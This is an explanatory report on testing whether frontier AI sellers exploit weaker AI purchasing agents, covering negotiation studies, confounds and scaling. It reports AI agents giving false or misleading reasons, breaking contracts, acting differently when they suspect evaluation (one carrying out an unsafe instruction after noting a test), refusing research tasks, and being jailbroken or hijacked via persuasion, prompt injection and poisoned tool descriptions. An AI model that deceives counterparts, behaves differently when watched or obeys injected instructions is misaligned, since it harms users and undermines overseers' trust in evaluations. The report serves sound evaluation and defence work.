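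Realistic products can widen the gap between strong and weak bargainers. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested eleven models against the same fixed counterpart, first with artificial prices and then with prices and product details from Amazon's catalogue. The ranking hardly changed, but the stronger half of the models tended to do better with the Amazon data and the weaker half worse. The stronger models used the public price information, while the weaker ones struggled with the wider range of prices. A staged negotiation with a price range of $8 to $12 might therefore underestimate what the maker would lose on real contracts.

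Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, concluded that better models are not better negotiators, which seems to contradict the findings above. They had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house, each against a copy of itself. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Human pairs typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000.

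When a model bargains with itself, it is always on both the winning and the losing side, so the price can reveal a bias towards buyers or sellers but not whether the model would beat a weaker one. In the study, sellers played by three of the four models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against instructions. Because these sellers were facing an equal, testers can't attribute the leaks to a more capable partner.

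### A complete grid of strong and weaker agents

Liang and Xu studied a contract much like the furniture maker's. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand for about 80 units or about 40. The two exchange messages and offers for up to ten rounds. Each offer specifies a quantity and a total payment. If they can't agree, both get nothing.

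The study included 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. To test unequal agents, Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini in both roles and compared the results with each model playing itself. Each of the four pairings negotiated 240 times and always reached a deal. The table shows the buyer's average share of the combined profit.

| | GPT-5-mini buys | GPT-5.2 buys |
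|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini sells | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 sells | 35.2% | 37.9% |

These four cells cover the language-model pairings needed to test a weakened agent, with one exception. If the full-strength agent is weaker than the frontier model, the test also needs to pair that agent with its equal. GPT-5-mini stands for the weakened agent and GPT-5.2 for the frontier model. When GPT-5-mini bought from GPT-5.2 instead of from a copy of itself, its share fell by 6.7 points and its average profit fell from $655 to $562. When it sold to GPT-5.2 instead of to a copy of itself, its average profit fell by a similar amount, from $777 to $680.

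The difference between the two buyers was much smaller against GPT-5.2, at 2.7 points. GPT-5.2 drove a hard bargain with both, so even the stronger buyer got little. A tester who ran only that comparison might mistake the small difference for a sign that the weaker agent was coping well.

GPT-5.2 gained partly by negotiating for longer. Negotiations lasted 2.46 rounds on average when it sold to GPT-5-mini and 2.03 when it bought from GPT-5-mini. A low limit on turns could therefore hide part of a frontier model's advantage.

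### Bad deals without a stronger partner

The 19.2% rate of loss-making contracts among Liang and Xu's lowest-tier models comes from equal pairings, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. The middle tier's rate was 0.6%. Within the lowest tier, GPT-4o-mini accepted such contracts in 36.2% of completed deals, Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only one of the three that could reason before answering.

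Most of these mistakes were arithmetic. In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. One buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units and said this would leave a small profit, though it could expect to earn only about $2,161 from them. Nobody had tricked it, so a weakened-agent test would count this loss as ordinary error.

Liang and Xu also varied GPT-5.2's reasoning effort. More effort led to quicker agreements but didn't significantly change how the two sides split the profit. GPT-5.2 was again playing against itself, so any advantage from extra reasoning would have tended to cancel out. Before using low effort as a handicap, the maker should lower it for the buyer alone and check that the buyer's results get worse.

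### Where the experiments agree and differ

In all three experiments, the more capable model of a family generally got better terms, whether it was buying or selling. This held for Claude, Qwen2.5 and the GPT-5 models. Between families, the developer can matter as much as capability. When Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different developers, swapping the roles changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 points, about the same as the 17-point swing between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The flagship Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the profit when it sold to the other developers' flagships. Project Deal couldn't detect this effect because all its agents were Claude models.

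The experiments differ on whether buyers or sellers lose more from having a weak agent. In Project Deal, buyers and sellers lost about the same amount. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, sellers lost far more. In Liang and Xu's grid, changing the seller's model moved the buyer's share by 6.7 or 14.4 points, depending on the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by 2.7 or 10.4 points. A known retail price may have protected the buyers in *The Automated but Risky Game*, whereas second-hand goods like those in Project Deal's office sale often have no obvious price.

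Weaker agents also differed in how many deals they closed. Haiku closed fewer than Opus, but GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen models closed more than average as sellers because they settled for thin profits. GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5. Neither the number of deals nor the average price alone would have shown this gap.

The results on instructions also seem to conflict, because the two studies varied different things. Asking for an aggressive agent changed little in Project Deal. Liang and Xu gave each side a discount factor, the fraction of its payoff that survived each extra round, and this mattered more than the model. In the GPT-5 pairings, the buyer's share was about 67% when the buyer's factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and about 26% when these were reversed. Both sides knew the factors, which changed how much each would lose by waiting, whereas telling an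 agent to be tough affects its style. If the maker tells the purchasing agent that the factory runs out of boxes on Friday, it should do so in every arm of the test.

The maker can also use these results to decide how many negotiations to run. On a range of $8 to $12 a box, GPT-5-mini's 6.7-point loss would be about 27 cents a box, and the 2.7-point difference between the two buyers would be about 11 cents. The buyer's share had a standard deviation of about 30 points within the middle and top tiers. If the maker's results vary as much, detecting a 6.7-point loss with 80% power would take about 310 negotiations per arm, and detecting a 2.7-point difference would take about 1,900. Keeping the deadline and other terms the same should reduce the variation, and so the number of negotiations needed.

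## Telling exploitation apart from incompetence and other confounds

A weakened purchasing agent that loses money to a frontier model may simply be too weak for the job. Incompetence is the main confound in a weakened-agent test. A confound is another cause that could produce the result the tester is looking for.

The cause of a bad deal hardly matters when a check runs before anyone signs a contract. Liang and Xu recommend that such checks treat arithmetic errors, failed checks on limits and ignored instructions alike. Forecasting requires knowing the cause, because the full-strength agent will make fewer arithmetic errors than its weakened stand-in, even if some other weaknesses grow with capability.

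### Splitting up a failure rate

Suppose the furniture maker runs both versions of its agent against the neutral script from the pairing grid and against a frontier model, and gets these failure rates:

| | Neutral partner | Frontier partner | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-strength agent | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| Weakened agent | 22% | 45% | 23 points |
| Difference between agents | 18 points | 35 points | 17 points |

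With the frontier partner, the weakened agent fails 45% of the time and the full-strength agent fails 10% of the time, a gap of 35 points. With the neutral script, which never exploits either agent, the gap is still 18 points. The remaining 17 points are the extra harm that the frontier partner does to the weaker agent. Comparing only the failure rates with the frontier partner would make this effect look about twice as large.

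In percentage points, then, the weakened agent looks much easier to exploit. In log-odds, it doesn't:

- Weakened agent: logit(0.45) − logit(0.22) = −0.20 + 1.27 = 1.07
- Full-strength agent: logit(0.10) − logit(0.04) = −2.20 + 3.18 = 0.98

The frontier partner has almost the same effect on both agents, multiplying the odds of failure by 2.9 for one and 2.7 for the other. The comparison comes out differently on other reasonable scales.

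| Scale for the frontier partner's effect | Full-strength agent | Weakened agent |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points added | 6 | 23 |
| Failure rate multiplied by | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Log-odds added | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| Share of otherwise sound runs spoiled | 6% | 29% |

The share in the last row is (F − N) / (1 − N), where N is the failure rate with the neutral partner and F is the failure rate with the frontier partner. This formula holds if ordinary mistakes and exploitation occur independently.

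All four rows are correct, but they measure different things. Percentage points suit a budget, since each failed contract costs about the same however common failures were before. The share of spoiled runs is closer to what people mean by exploitability, if the independence assumption is reasonable. Logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses log-odds, so a tester may end up with that scale without having chosen it. Anyone who chooses a scale after seeing the results can pick the one that supports the conclusion they want. The maker should therefore fix the scale beforehand and report all four failure rates, so that others can redo the calculation.

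Noise also affects the scales differently. With 200 runs in each of the four combinations, the 17-point figure has a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 27 points. The gap between the two log-odds effects is 0.08, with an interval of roughly −0.9 to 1.0. This second interval is so wide mainly because the full-strength agent fails only about 8 times in 200 runs with the neutral script. The log-odds result therefore doesn't show that the frontier partner affects both agents equally.

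The subtraction also works only if the agent makes as many ordinary mistakes with a frontier model as with a script. It may make more because a frontier model writes longer messages and more complicated contracts, or fewer because the model corrects the agent's arithmetic. The maker can check by adding an arm in which the same frontier model is instructed to offer a fair deal. If the weakened agent fails 30% of those runs, 8 of the 23 added percentage points come from the difficulty of dealing with a frontier model, and 15 from how that model behaves when it pursues a profit.

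### Differences in training

An older or smaller stand-in may fail because its safety training was different. One sign of this is that it gives in to everyone, including a script that repeats a demand without giving a reason.

Training can also make a model too agreeable. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) gives this as a possible explanation for early concessions, separate from poor reasoning. Developers train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, so a model may learn to accept the other side's view of a deal even when it could work out a better one.

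To tell agreeableness from inability, the maker can give the contract to a fresh copy of the weakened agent and ask what the disputed clause would cost. If the copy gets it wrong, the agent probably lacked the ability. If the copy gets it right, the agent could have worked out the cost, but it may have overlooked the clause while bargaining because no one asked about it directly. Comparing the results with those of a low-effort version of the original model also helps.

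The partner's training also matters. Liang and Xu advise testing the specific pair of models that will interact, because the developer can matter as much as capability, and a model's results against copies of itself don't carry over directly to pairings with other models.

The maker should keep the weakened agent in the same model family as the agent under test. Because it doesn't know which model its suppliers will use, it should also test against sellers running frontier models from at least two developers. If the failure rate is 45% with one seller and 25% with an equally capable one, the capability gap can't explain the difference, and the maker should report both figures.

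### Muddle mistaken for intent

Very weak models sometimes lose track of a negotiation. A buyer may start arguing for a higher price or quote an offer nobody made. A grader looking for deception can easily mistake these errors for lies.

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had a small model watch the seller in a used-car negotiation and warn the buyer of deception. In a sample they checked, 65% of the warnings about a 2-billion-parameter seller were correct, compared with 90% and 95% for two larger sellers. They noticed that the smallest seller sometimes became confused about its role.

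The audit covered only 20 warnings per seller, and the researchers labelled them themselves. Thirteen correct warnings out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 85%. Still, the result is a good reason to check a grader separately on weakened and full-strength agents, since a grader that works well on one may not work on the other.

Reading an agent's reasoning doesn't always settle what it intended. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a workplace in which agents assigned tasks for employees, two of whom privately refused to work with a colleague. Of 135 agents that tried to act on this refusal, 107 gave false or misleading reasons for it, though nobody had instructed them to deceive. In their reasoning, agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim but still concluded that the claim wasn't false.

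Taraz and colleagues therefore left intent out of their definition. They counted a statement as a false claim when the agent's own information contradicted it and the agent used it to get the outcome it wanted or to deflect a question. The maker can apply the same rule to sellers and also record which side each false statement helps. A confused seller should misstate the freight cost in the buyer's favour about as often as in its own, while a dishonest one will nearly always misstate it in its own.

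Even consistent bad behaviour can have an innocent cause. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) lists misunderstood instructions, sensitivity to prompt wording and associations from training as possible causes. To test for these, the maker can reword the seller's instructions and add a condition in which the seller earns a fixed fee whatever the price. If the seller keeps making false claims when they can't raise its earnings, profit is unlikely to be the reason.

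Changing a task's difficulty can show whether an agent fails because it can't do the task or because it won't. In Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, agents negotiated a catering contract and then had to carry it out over several weeks while prices changed and stock spoiled. Agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes, and kept doing so when the contracts became easier to satisfy. Prompts that forbade or penalised breaches cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, so most of the agents that broke contracts could evidently have kept them.

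### Missing information mistaken for missing skill

If only the seller knows the price of cardboard, even a highly capable buyer may get a bad deal. In a bargaining experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a supplier that knew the maximum price the purchaser would pay exploited that knowledge. If a tester gives such information only to the frontier model, the test measures the effect of that information as well as the capability gap.

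The tester also can't assume that knowing less always hurts. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that the uninformed side often came out ahead when models bargained against copies of themselves. The uninformed agent didn't know the other side's limit and opened with a demand beyond it in 66% to 71% of trials, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides had full information. It then conceded more than usual but still finished ahead. The informed agent opened less aggressively and conceded more than it would have under full information. A small model, Qwen3-8B, did not show this effect, so the effect may depend on capability.

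*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its agents understood their partners' preferences well but did not reliably use that knowledge to help themselves. When only the seller knew the buyer's preferences, the buyer's result improved by 0.07 on the study's utility scale and the seller's fell slightly.

The maker should therefore measure the effect of information directly. It can run each pairing twice, once with the information each side will have in deployment and once with both sides knowing the same facts about the market. If the weakened agent does as well as the full-strength one in the second run, its losses in the first came from missing information, which the maker can fix by subscribing to a price index.

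If the agent gets the missing fact and still loses, it probably lacks the skill to use it. The 2-billion-parameter buyer in the used-car study often accepted a bad deal after being warned that the seller was hiding something. To confirm that skill is the problem, a tester would give a more capable buyer the same warnings.

### Authority and bargaining power

A partner can win because of its position rather than its ability. A seller has an advantage, whichever model it runs on, if it speaks last, has other customers waiting or can impose a penalty.

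*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) isolated this effect by using the same model in every role. Four agents shared a pool of $120. In each of up to 12 rounds, every agent could take up to $30, and then whatever remained doubled, to a maximum of $120. The pool collapsed if less than $12 was left. In the unequal versions, one agent moved last, after seeing what the others took. This agent was either a "boss" with the same $30 cap or a "king" that could take everything.

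Giving one agent this power cut the survival rate (the share of games in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds) by an average of 64.9% across eleven models. The rate fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king, and 87.3% with a king that could also misreport the size of the pool. Each model played only five games per version, so the figures for individual models are rough.

Borah also tested six of the models on the reasoning the game required, but their scores explained little about how long the pool lasted. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in every test question, yet the pool collapsed almost immediately when GPT-4o-mini was king. The share that the powerful agent took was a much better predictor of how long the pool lasted, with a correlation of −0.93. If the king had been a frontier model and the others weakened agents, a tester could easily have blamed the collapse on the capability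 gap.

Telling an agent in its instructions that it has power may affect its behavior less than a rule that gives it power, such as one that lets it take the whole pool. When Shah and colleagues told models that they had strong or weak alternatives, or more or less time, the models mostly ignored this information. Sellers in a weak position still opened at extreme prices, and models conceded more when they were in a strong position than when they were in a weak one.

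The maker should give both sides the same number of turns, the same right to walk away and equally good alternatives. If real suppliers have more power than that, it can test that advantage in a separate arm, which it should also run with two equally capable agents. If the buyer loses 20 cents a box with equally matched agents too, those 20 cents come from the supplier's stronger bargaining position.

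### Partners that hold back

The confounds so far mostly make the capability gap look more dangerous than it is, but a frontier model that declines to exploit anyone makes it look less dangerous. The signs of this are a low failure rate together with refusals, or a seller that volunteers the buyer's best option.

The tester's own wording can cause this. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), researchers offered competing models a secret tool and told them it was unfair to the other players. Refusals came when the researchers added ethical cues to the offer, which a real attacker would have no reason to do. An instruction to "deceive the buyer" may work as a warning in the same way. A dishonest supplier would more likely write that buyers rarely check the freight table, so the maker should test that kind of wording too.

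A refusal can also look like good behaviour in the totals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no cases of the models it tested sabotaging safety research, but two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in some of the research tasks. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so the maker should report refusals separately from runs in which the seller bargained and did no harm.

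A script that cheats by fixed rules can test whether the weakened agent is exploitable. Sajja and Zimmermann built computed partners for their contract game, including one that keeps its side of the contract and one that exploits anyone who does. Suppose a cheating script harms the weakened agent in 50% of runs, while the frontier model harms it in 20%. The agent is clearly exploitable, and the transcripts should show whether the frontier model held back or lacked the script's tricks.

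### Partners that recognise a test

A frontier model may behave differently because it suspects the negotiation is staged. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

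A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments with conflicting results. In some, a model's stated suspicion had little effect, while in others it made the model refuse more or take fewer covert actions. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. This is only a correlation, and the riskiest tasks may have been the least obviously staged. In one episode, a model noted that the situation was a simulated test in which refusing might be correct, then carried out the unsafe instruction.

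An agent's belief about what a test is for may affect its results more than knowing that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct or an incorrect objective shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. All six models studied also did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, so test results don't always overstate how well a model does in practice.

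A small experiment fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line telling the model that its task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed the test's objective as well as its existence. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment.

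Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that an investigator with access to the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives almost no indication of how the choices changed, or by how much. The furniture maker has the same problem, since a seller may bargain gently if it believes it is in an honesty test, or push harder than it would for a real supplier if it believes it is in a bargaining contest.

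The maker can estimate how much the frontier model's suspicions affect the result by running three versions of the same negotiation, telling the model nothing in the first, that the test measures honesty in the second, and that it measures profit in the third. If the failure rates are 45%, 43% and 46%, suspicion probably matters little here. If they are 45%, 15% and 60%, the 45% depends heavily on what the model has guessed about the test.

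More realistic material also helps. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes removing identifying details from real past conversations and having the new model continue them. The maker could do the same with real supplier exchanges. To check whether the staged negotiations are convincing, it can give the frontier model a mixture of real and staged ones and ask which are which. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish this ability from a model's tendency to ask unprompted whether it is being tested. The difference matters because a model that never mentions a test may still be able to recognise one.

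The buyer can also recognise a test, and the full-strength version may be better at recognising one than the weakened version. If suspicion makes the full-strength buyer check every clause, the comparison will overstate how much its extra ability would protect it in real use. The maker should look for signs of suspicion in both buyers' transcripts as well as the seller's.

### Symptoms and controls

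| Confound | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't do the task | It also fails with a neutral script | Subtract the neutral rate on a scale fixed beforehand; add a fair frontier partner |
| Different safety training | It gives way to demands that come without reasons | Add a weakened agent with the original weights; test its understanding separately |
| Model family or developer | Results change with an equally capable partner from another developer | Keep the agent's family fixed; use partners from at least two developers |
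| Muddle mistaken for intent | False statements help either side about equally | Check the grader at each strength; remove the reward for lying |
| Missing information | The gap between agents closes when both sides know the same facts | Run each pairing with equal and unequal information |
| Authority or bargaining power | The same side wins when both agents use one model | Equalise turns, alternatives and rights; test power in its own arm |
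| The partner won't exploit | Refusals, or less harm than a cheating script causes | Use realistic instructions; report refusals separately |
| The partner recognises a test | Its behaviour changes with the stated purpose of the test | Vary the stated purpose; start from real exchanges |

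## Whether weaknesses found in smaller agents carry over to larger ones

Suppose the furniture maker has dealt with the confounds, and a frontier seller still exploits the maker's weakened purchasing agent in 40% of negotiations. The maker wants to know whether next year's sellers will do the same to the full-strength agent. That depends on whether the gap-only assumption holds, which can differ from one weakness to another.

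### When only the gap matters

As the earlier example of a buyer and a seller showed, the same gap in general ability produces the same gap in skill only if both sides' skill rises at the same rate. Call the agent that takes advantage the exploiter and the other the defender, and let m_E and m_D be the points of skill that each gains per point of general ability. Raising both agents by L points then changes the exploiter's advantage by

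(m_E − m_D) × L

With slopes of 1.2 and 0.8, raising both agents by 500 points adds 600 points to the exploiter's skill and 400 to the defender's, a gain of 200 points on the defender. By the Elo formula, the defender's chance of winning a previously even contest falls to 24%. With the slopes reversed, it would rise to 76%.

For the gap-only assumption to hold, the slopes must be equal, both agents must be in the range where extra ability still improves their skill, and the outcome must depend only on the difference in skill. The last condition fails if the weakened agent and the agent under test had different safety training.

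In a weakened-agent test, L is the size of the handicap, because the weakened agent and today's frontier model are both that far below the pair they represent. The possible error therefore grows the further ahead the test forecasts. With slopes of 1.2 and 0.8, if the test shows an even contest, the full-strength agent would have a 44% chance of winning if the handicap was 100 Elo points, and 39% if it was 200.

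### Slopes in Mafia and Debate

Engels and colleagues measured such slopes in early 2025, using models that ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to a version of ChatGPT-4o. One of their games was Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. Each night the killer eliminates a player, and each day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote to eliminate someone. More capable models were better in both roles, but the villagers' skill at detecting deception rose faster with general ability than the killer's skill at deceiving.

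In the Debate game, two models argued for opposite answers to a question and a third, the defender, judged who was right. In three of the four sets of questions, judges improved with general ability while debaters stayed about the same. The researchers expected this pattern because the debaters oppose each other. In the fourth set, neither role improved much. Each set had only 20 questions.

If bargaining works like these two games, testing weakened agents will overstate the danger, because the defender gains more than the exploiter as both improve. Mafia is the closer comparison for the purchasing agent, which has to detect a seller's deception without anyone arguing against the seller. But the purchasing agent negotiates alone, while a villager in Mafia can discuss suspicions with four others.

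Liang and Xu's bargaining results point weakly in the other direction. When buyer and seller were evenly matched, the buyer's share was 4 points lower for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5-mini, so the seller seems to have gained more from the higher capability level. But results varied so much between negotiations that the difference could easily be chance.

### The best evidence that the gap matters

Panfilov and colleagues provide the strongest support for the gap-only assumption. They had language models try to talk other models into breaking their safety rules, in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. The 29 targets ranged from Llama 2 and Vicuna, released in 2023, to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from spring 2025. The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training so that an attacker's refusal wouldn't be mistaken for the target's robustness.

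They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exams, and took the gap in log-odds. For each target, they then fitted a line to the log-odds of the attacker's success rate s:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = k × gap + b

On the original scale, this line is an S-shaped curve. Attackers nearly always succeed when they are far ahead and nearly always fail when far behind. For forecasting, the researchers used a median line with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

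| Attacker's and target's exam scores | Gap in log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 62% | +0.90 | 68% |
| Equal | 0 | 31% |
| 62% and 80% | −0.90 | 9% |

The researchers also compared a curve fitted only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family with results for reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. The curve matched those results closely, even though the models came from other developers and were more capable than any Qwen2.5 model.

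However, these frontier targets were more capable than every attacker in the study, so the comparison covers only negative gaps. In a weakened-agent test, the gap is positive because the partner is more capable than the weakened agent. The Qwen2.5 match therefore doesn't show that the curve holds for new models in the positive range the furniture maker cares about.

Four early Llama models, Llama 2 in three sizes and Llama 3 8B, were far more robust than their exam scores predicted. According to their fitted lines, an equally capable attacker would succeed only 2% to 14% of the time. The researchers suspect heavy safety training, since Llama 2 was known for refusing even harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend, so a tester who had used Llama 2 as a stand-in for them would have badly underestimated how easily attackers could manipulate them.

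### What the same study shows at a fixed gap

For a fixed target, the capability gap between attacker and target rises with the attacker's own ability, so a line that fits the results well doesn't show which of the two matters. Comparing targets can help separate them, because if only the gap mattered, every target would have the same line.

The published lines differ between targets. When attacker and target are equally capable, the attacker's fitted success rate is 79% for a Qwen2.5 target with 0.5 billion parameters and 94% for the 72-billion-parameter version, with some rises and falls at the sizes between. The difference is larger in the later Llama models, from 18% for Llama 3.2 1B to 82% for Llama 3.1 70B. Equally matched attackers therefore did better when both models were more capable.

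Part of this rise probably comes from attackers that were too weak. The smallest attackers often produced incoherent text, and the study counted an attempt without a usable message as a failure. A tiny attacker facing a tiny target may therefore be in the flat range where neither has the minimum ability for the task. That would explain the low rate for Llama 3.2 1B better than it would explain the difference between Llama 3.1 8B (39%) and Llama 3.1 70B (82%).

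The individual lines are also a reason to doubt the percentages in the table above. With the four exceptional Llama models excluded, 22 of the 23 listed targets have a fitted success rate above 31% at equal ability. The median line is a better guide to how quickly the success rate changes with the gap than to the success rate itself. The success rate also depends on the test. When Panfilov and colleagues tried a second set of harmful requests, attackers succeeded more often, but the curves kept their shape.

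Success rates vary even more among newer models when there is no capability gap between attacker and target. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade copies of themselves to write essays they would normally refuse to write. Grok 4.20 succeeded 0% of the time, Qwen3.5 28% and Claude Opus 4.7 65%.

### Red-teaming competitions

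Two public competitions have tested whether more capable agents are harder to attack. The same pool of people attacked every model. If the capability gap between attacker and model determined the results, the more capable models should have been clearly safer.

The first competition ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden purchase. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the 2025 report on the competition, found only a limited correlation between robustness and a model's size, capability or computation at the time of use. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness.

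*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second competition. Its 464 participants hid instructions in material that agents would read, such as emails and web pages, and tried to keep the user from noticing. Attack success rates against the 13 models, mostly from 2025, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were slightly safer, but the correlation between capability and attack success (−0.31) was not statistically significant (p = 0.3).

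With 13 models, a standard 95% interval for this correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. The models were also more alike in ability than those in the study by Panfilov and colleagues, which makes a trend harder to see. Still, the developer clearly mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a science exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

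Within a model family, capability may be a better guide. In the second competition, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. But this pattern doesn't hold for every developer. *INFUSE* (2026), another test of hidden instructions, found attack success rates of 8.4% for GPT-5-Nano, 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. Using GPT-5-Nano as a stand-in for GPT-5 would have underestimated the success rate by about two thirds.

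### Whether the same attack works on both

Even if a smaller and a larger agent fail equally often, they may fail for different reasons. Dziemian and colleagues checked this by taking 2,679 attacks that had worked on some model and trying them on all the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models.

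For the furniture maker, this means that the tricks that fooled the weakened agent are a poor guide to what will fool the full-strength one. The few that also work on the full-strength agent deserve the most attention, because they probably exploit something that many models share. The first competition also found that models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, which is another reason to choose a weakened agent from the same family.

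The participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model and try it on the next, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are. Some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model where they had first worked, so a single failed repetition doesn't prove that a weakness is gone.

### Persuasion and bad information

How easily a model is persuaded doesn't seem to depend much on its size. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen and Petersen, 2026), seven open-weight models exchanged answers and explanations when they disagreed about a language task. Small models could be as persuasive as larger ones and just as good at resisting them. How far a model changed its mind depended more on the model itself than on the one persuading it. This complicates weakened-agent tests, which replace the model being persuaded with a weaker one.

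Reasoning may help both the exploiter and the defender, but by different amounts. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), reasoning models became 21 percentage points more persuasive on average when they showed their reasoning, and up to 10 points less likely to accept a wrong argument. If persuasion and resistance improved at those rates as models became more capable, the exploiter would gain more than the defender. However, meaningless padding could be as persuasive as real reasoning, so some of the 21 points may come from length rather than ability.

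Agents can also perform worse because of incomplete or wrong information that nobody planted. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models office tasks and tool-use tasks, then repeated them with missing, irrelevant or incorrect information. More capable models lost a slightly smaller share of their scores, but the trend was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on a general index, yet Pro lost 4.4% of its score on the office tasks and Flash lost 46.6%. Both lost about 24% on the tool-use tasks.

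A tester who used Flash as a weaker version of Pro would have predicted Pro's results correctly on one kind of task and been off by a factor of ten on the other. The figures are uncertain because there were only 25 tasks of each kind. But the ten models' rankings on the two kinds of task were almost unrelated, so the maker can't infer how its agent handles a faulty price list from how it handles a faulty tool.

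### Weaknesses that grow with capability

Some attacks work only on agents capable enough to carry them out. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 with tools whose descriptions contained harmful instructions. GPT-4o carried out the instructions 99.7% of the time and Qwen3 32B 72.3%. The researchers concluded that the attacks sometimes failed on smaller models because those models couldn't follow the several steps involved.

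The difference between Qwen3 32B and GPT-4o came mostly from two of the six kinds of harm. Qwen3 complied with instructions to run commands on the computer in 15% of runs, while GPT-4o complied in 98%. On three other kinds of harm, Qwen3 complied at least 96% of the time. It completed the user's own task in 98% of runs, so it was a competent agent that lacked particular skills. GPT-4o complied more often than several newer models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, so the ranking reflects training as well as capability.

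A more recent example varies a single model's ability by changing its reasoning effort. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a robot arm in 36 tasks that would cause harm if completed. In one, a user innocently asks it to wipe a power strip, but the cloth is visibly wet. Unsafe outcomes rose from 72% at low effort to 75% at medium and 94% at high. The difference between low and medium is only one task, but the increase from medium to high is unlikely to be due to chance.

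The model never refused or asked for confirmation at any of the three effort levels. In every run, it either caused the harm or tried to and failed. Its judgement was therefore equally bad at every level, and only its competence improved with more effort. A low-effort test that counted only completed harm would have underestimated the problem at high effort, while counting attempts would have given a rate of 100% at every level.

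This suggests separating two probabilities:

chance of harm = chance that the agent goes along × chance that it can carry out the harmful action

Suppose a seller asks a purchasing agent to register for an automatic reordering scheme with a hidden price increase. A weakened agent agrees 60% of the time but can complete the registration form only 30% of the time, so it comes to harm in 18% of negotiations. The full-strength agent agrees only 40% of the time but can complete the form 95% of the time, so it comes to harm in 38%. The weakened agent comes to harm about half as often, despite being less sceptical, because it often can't complete the form.

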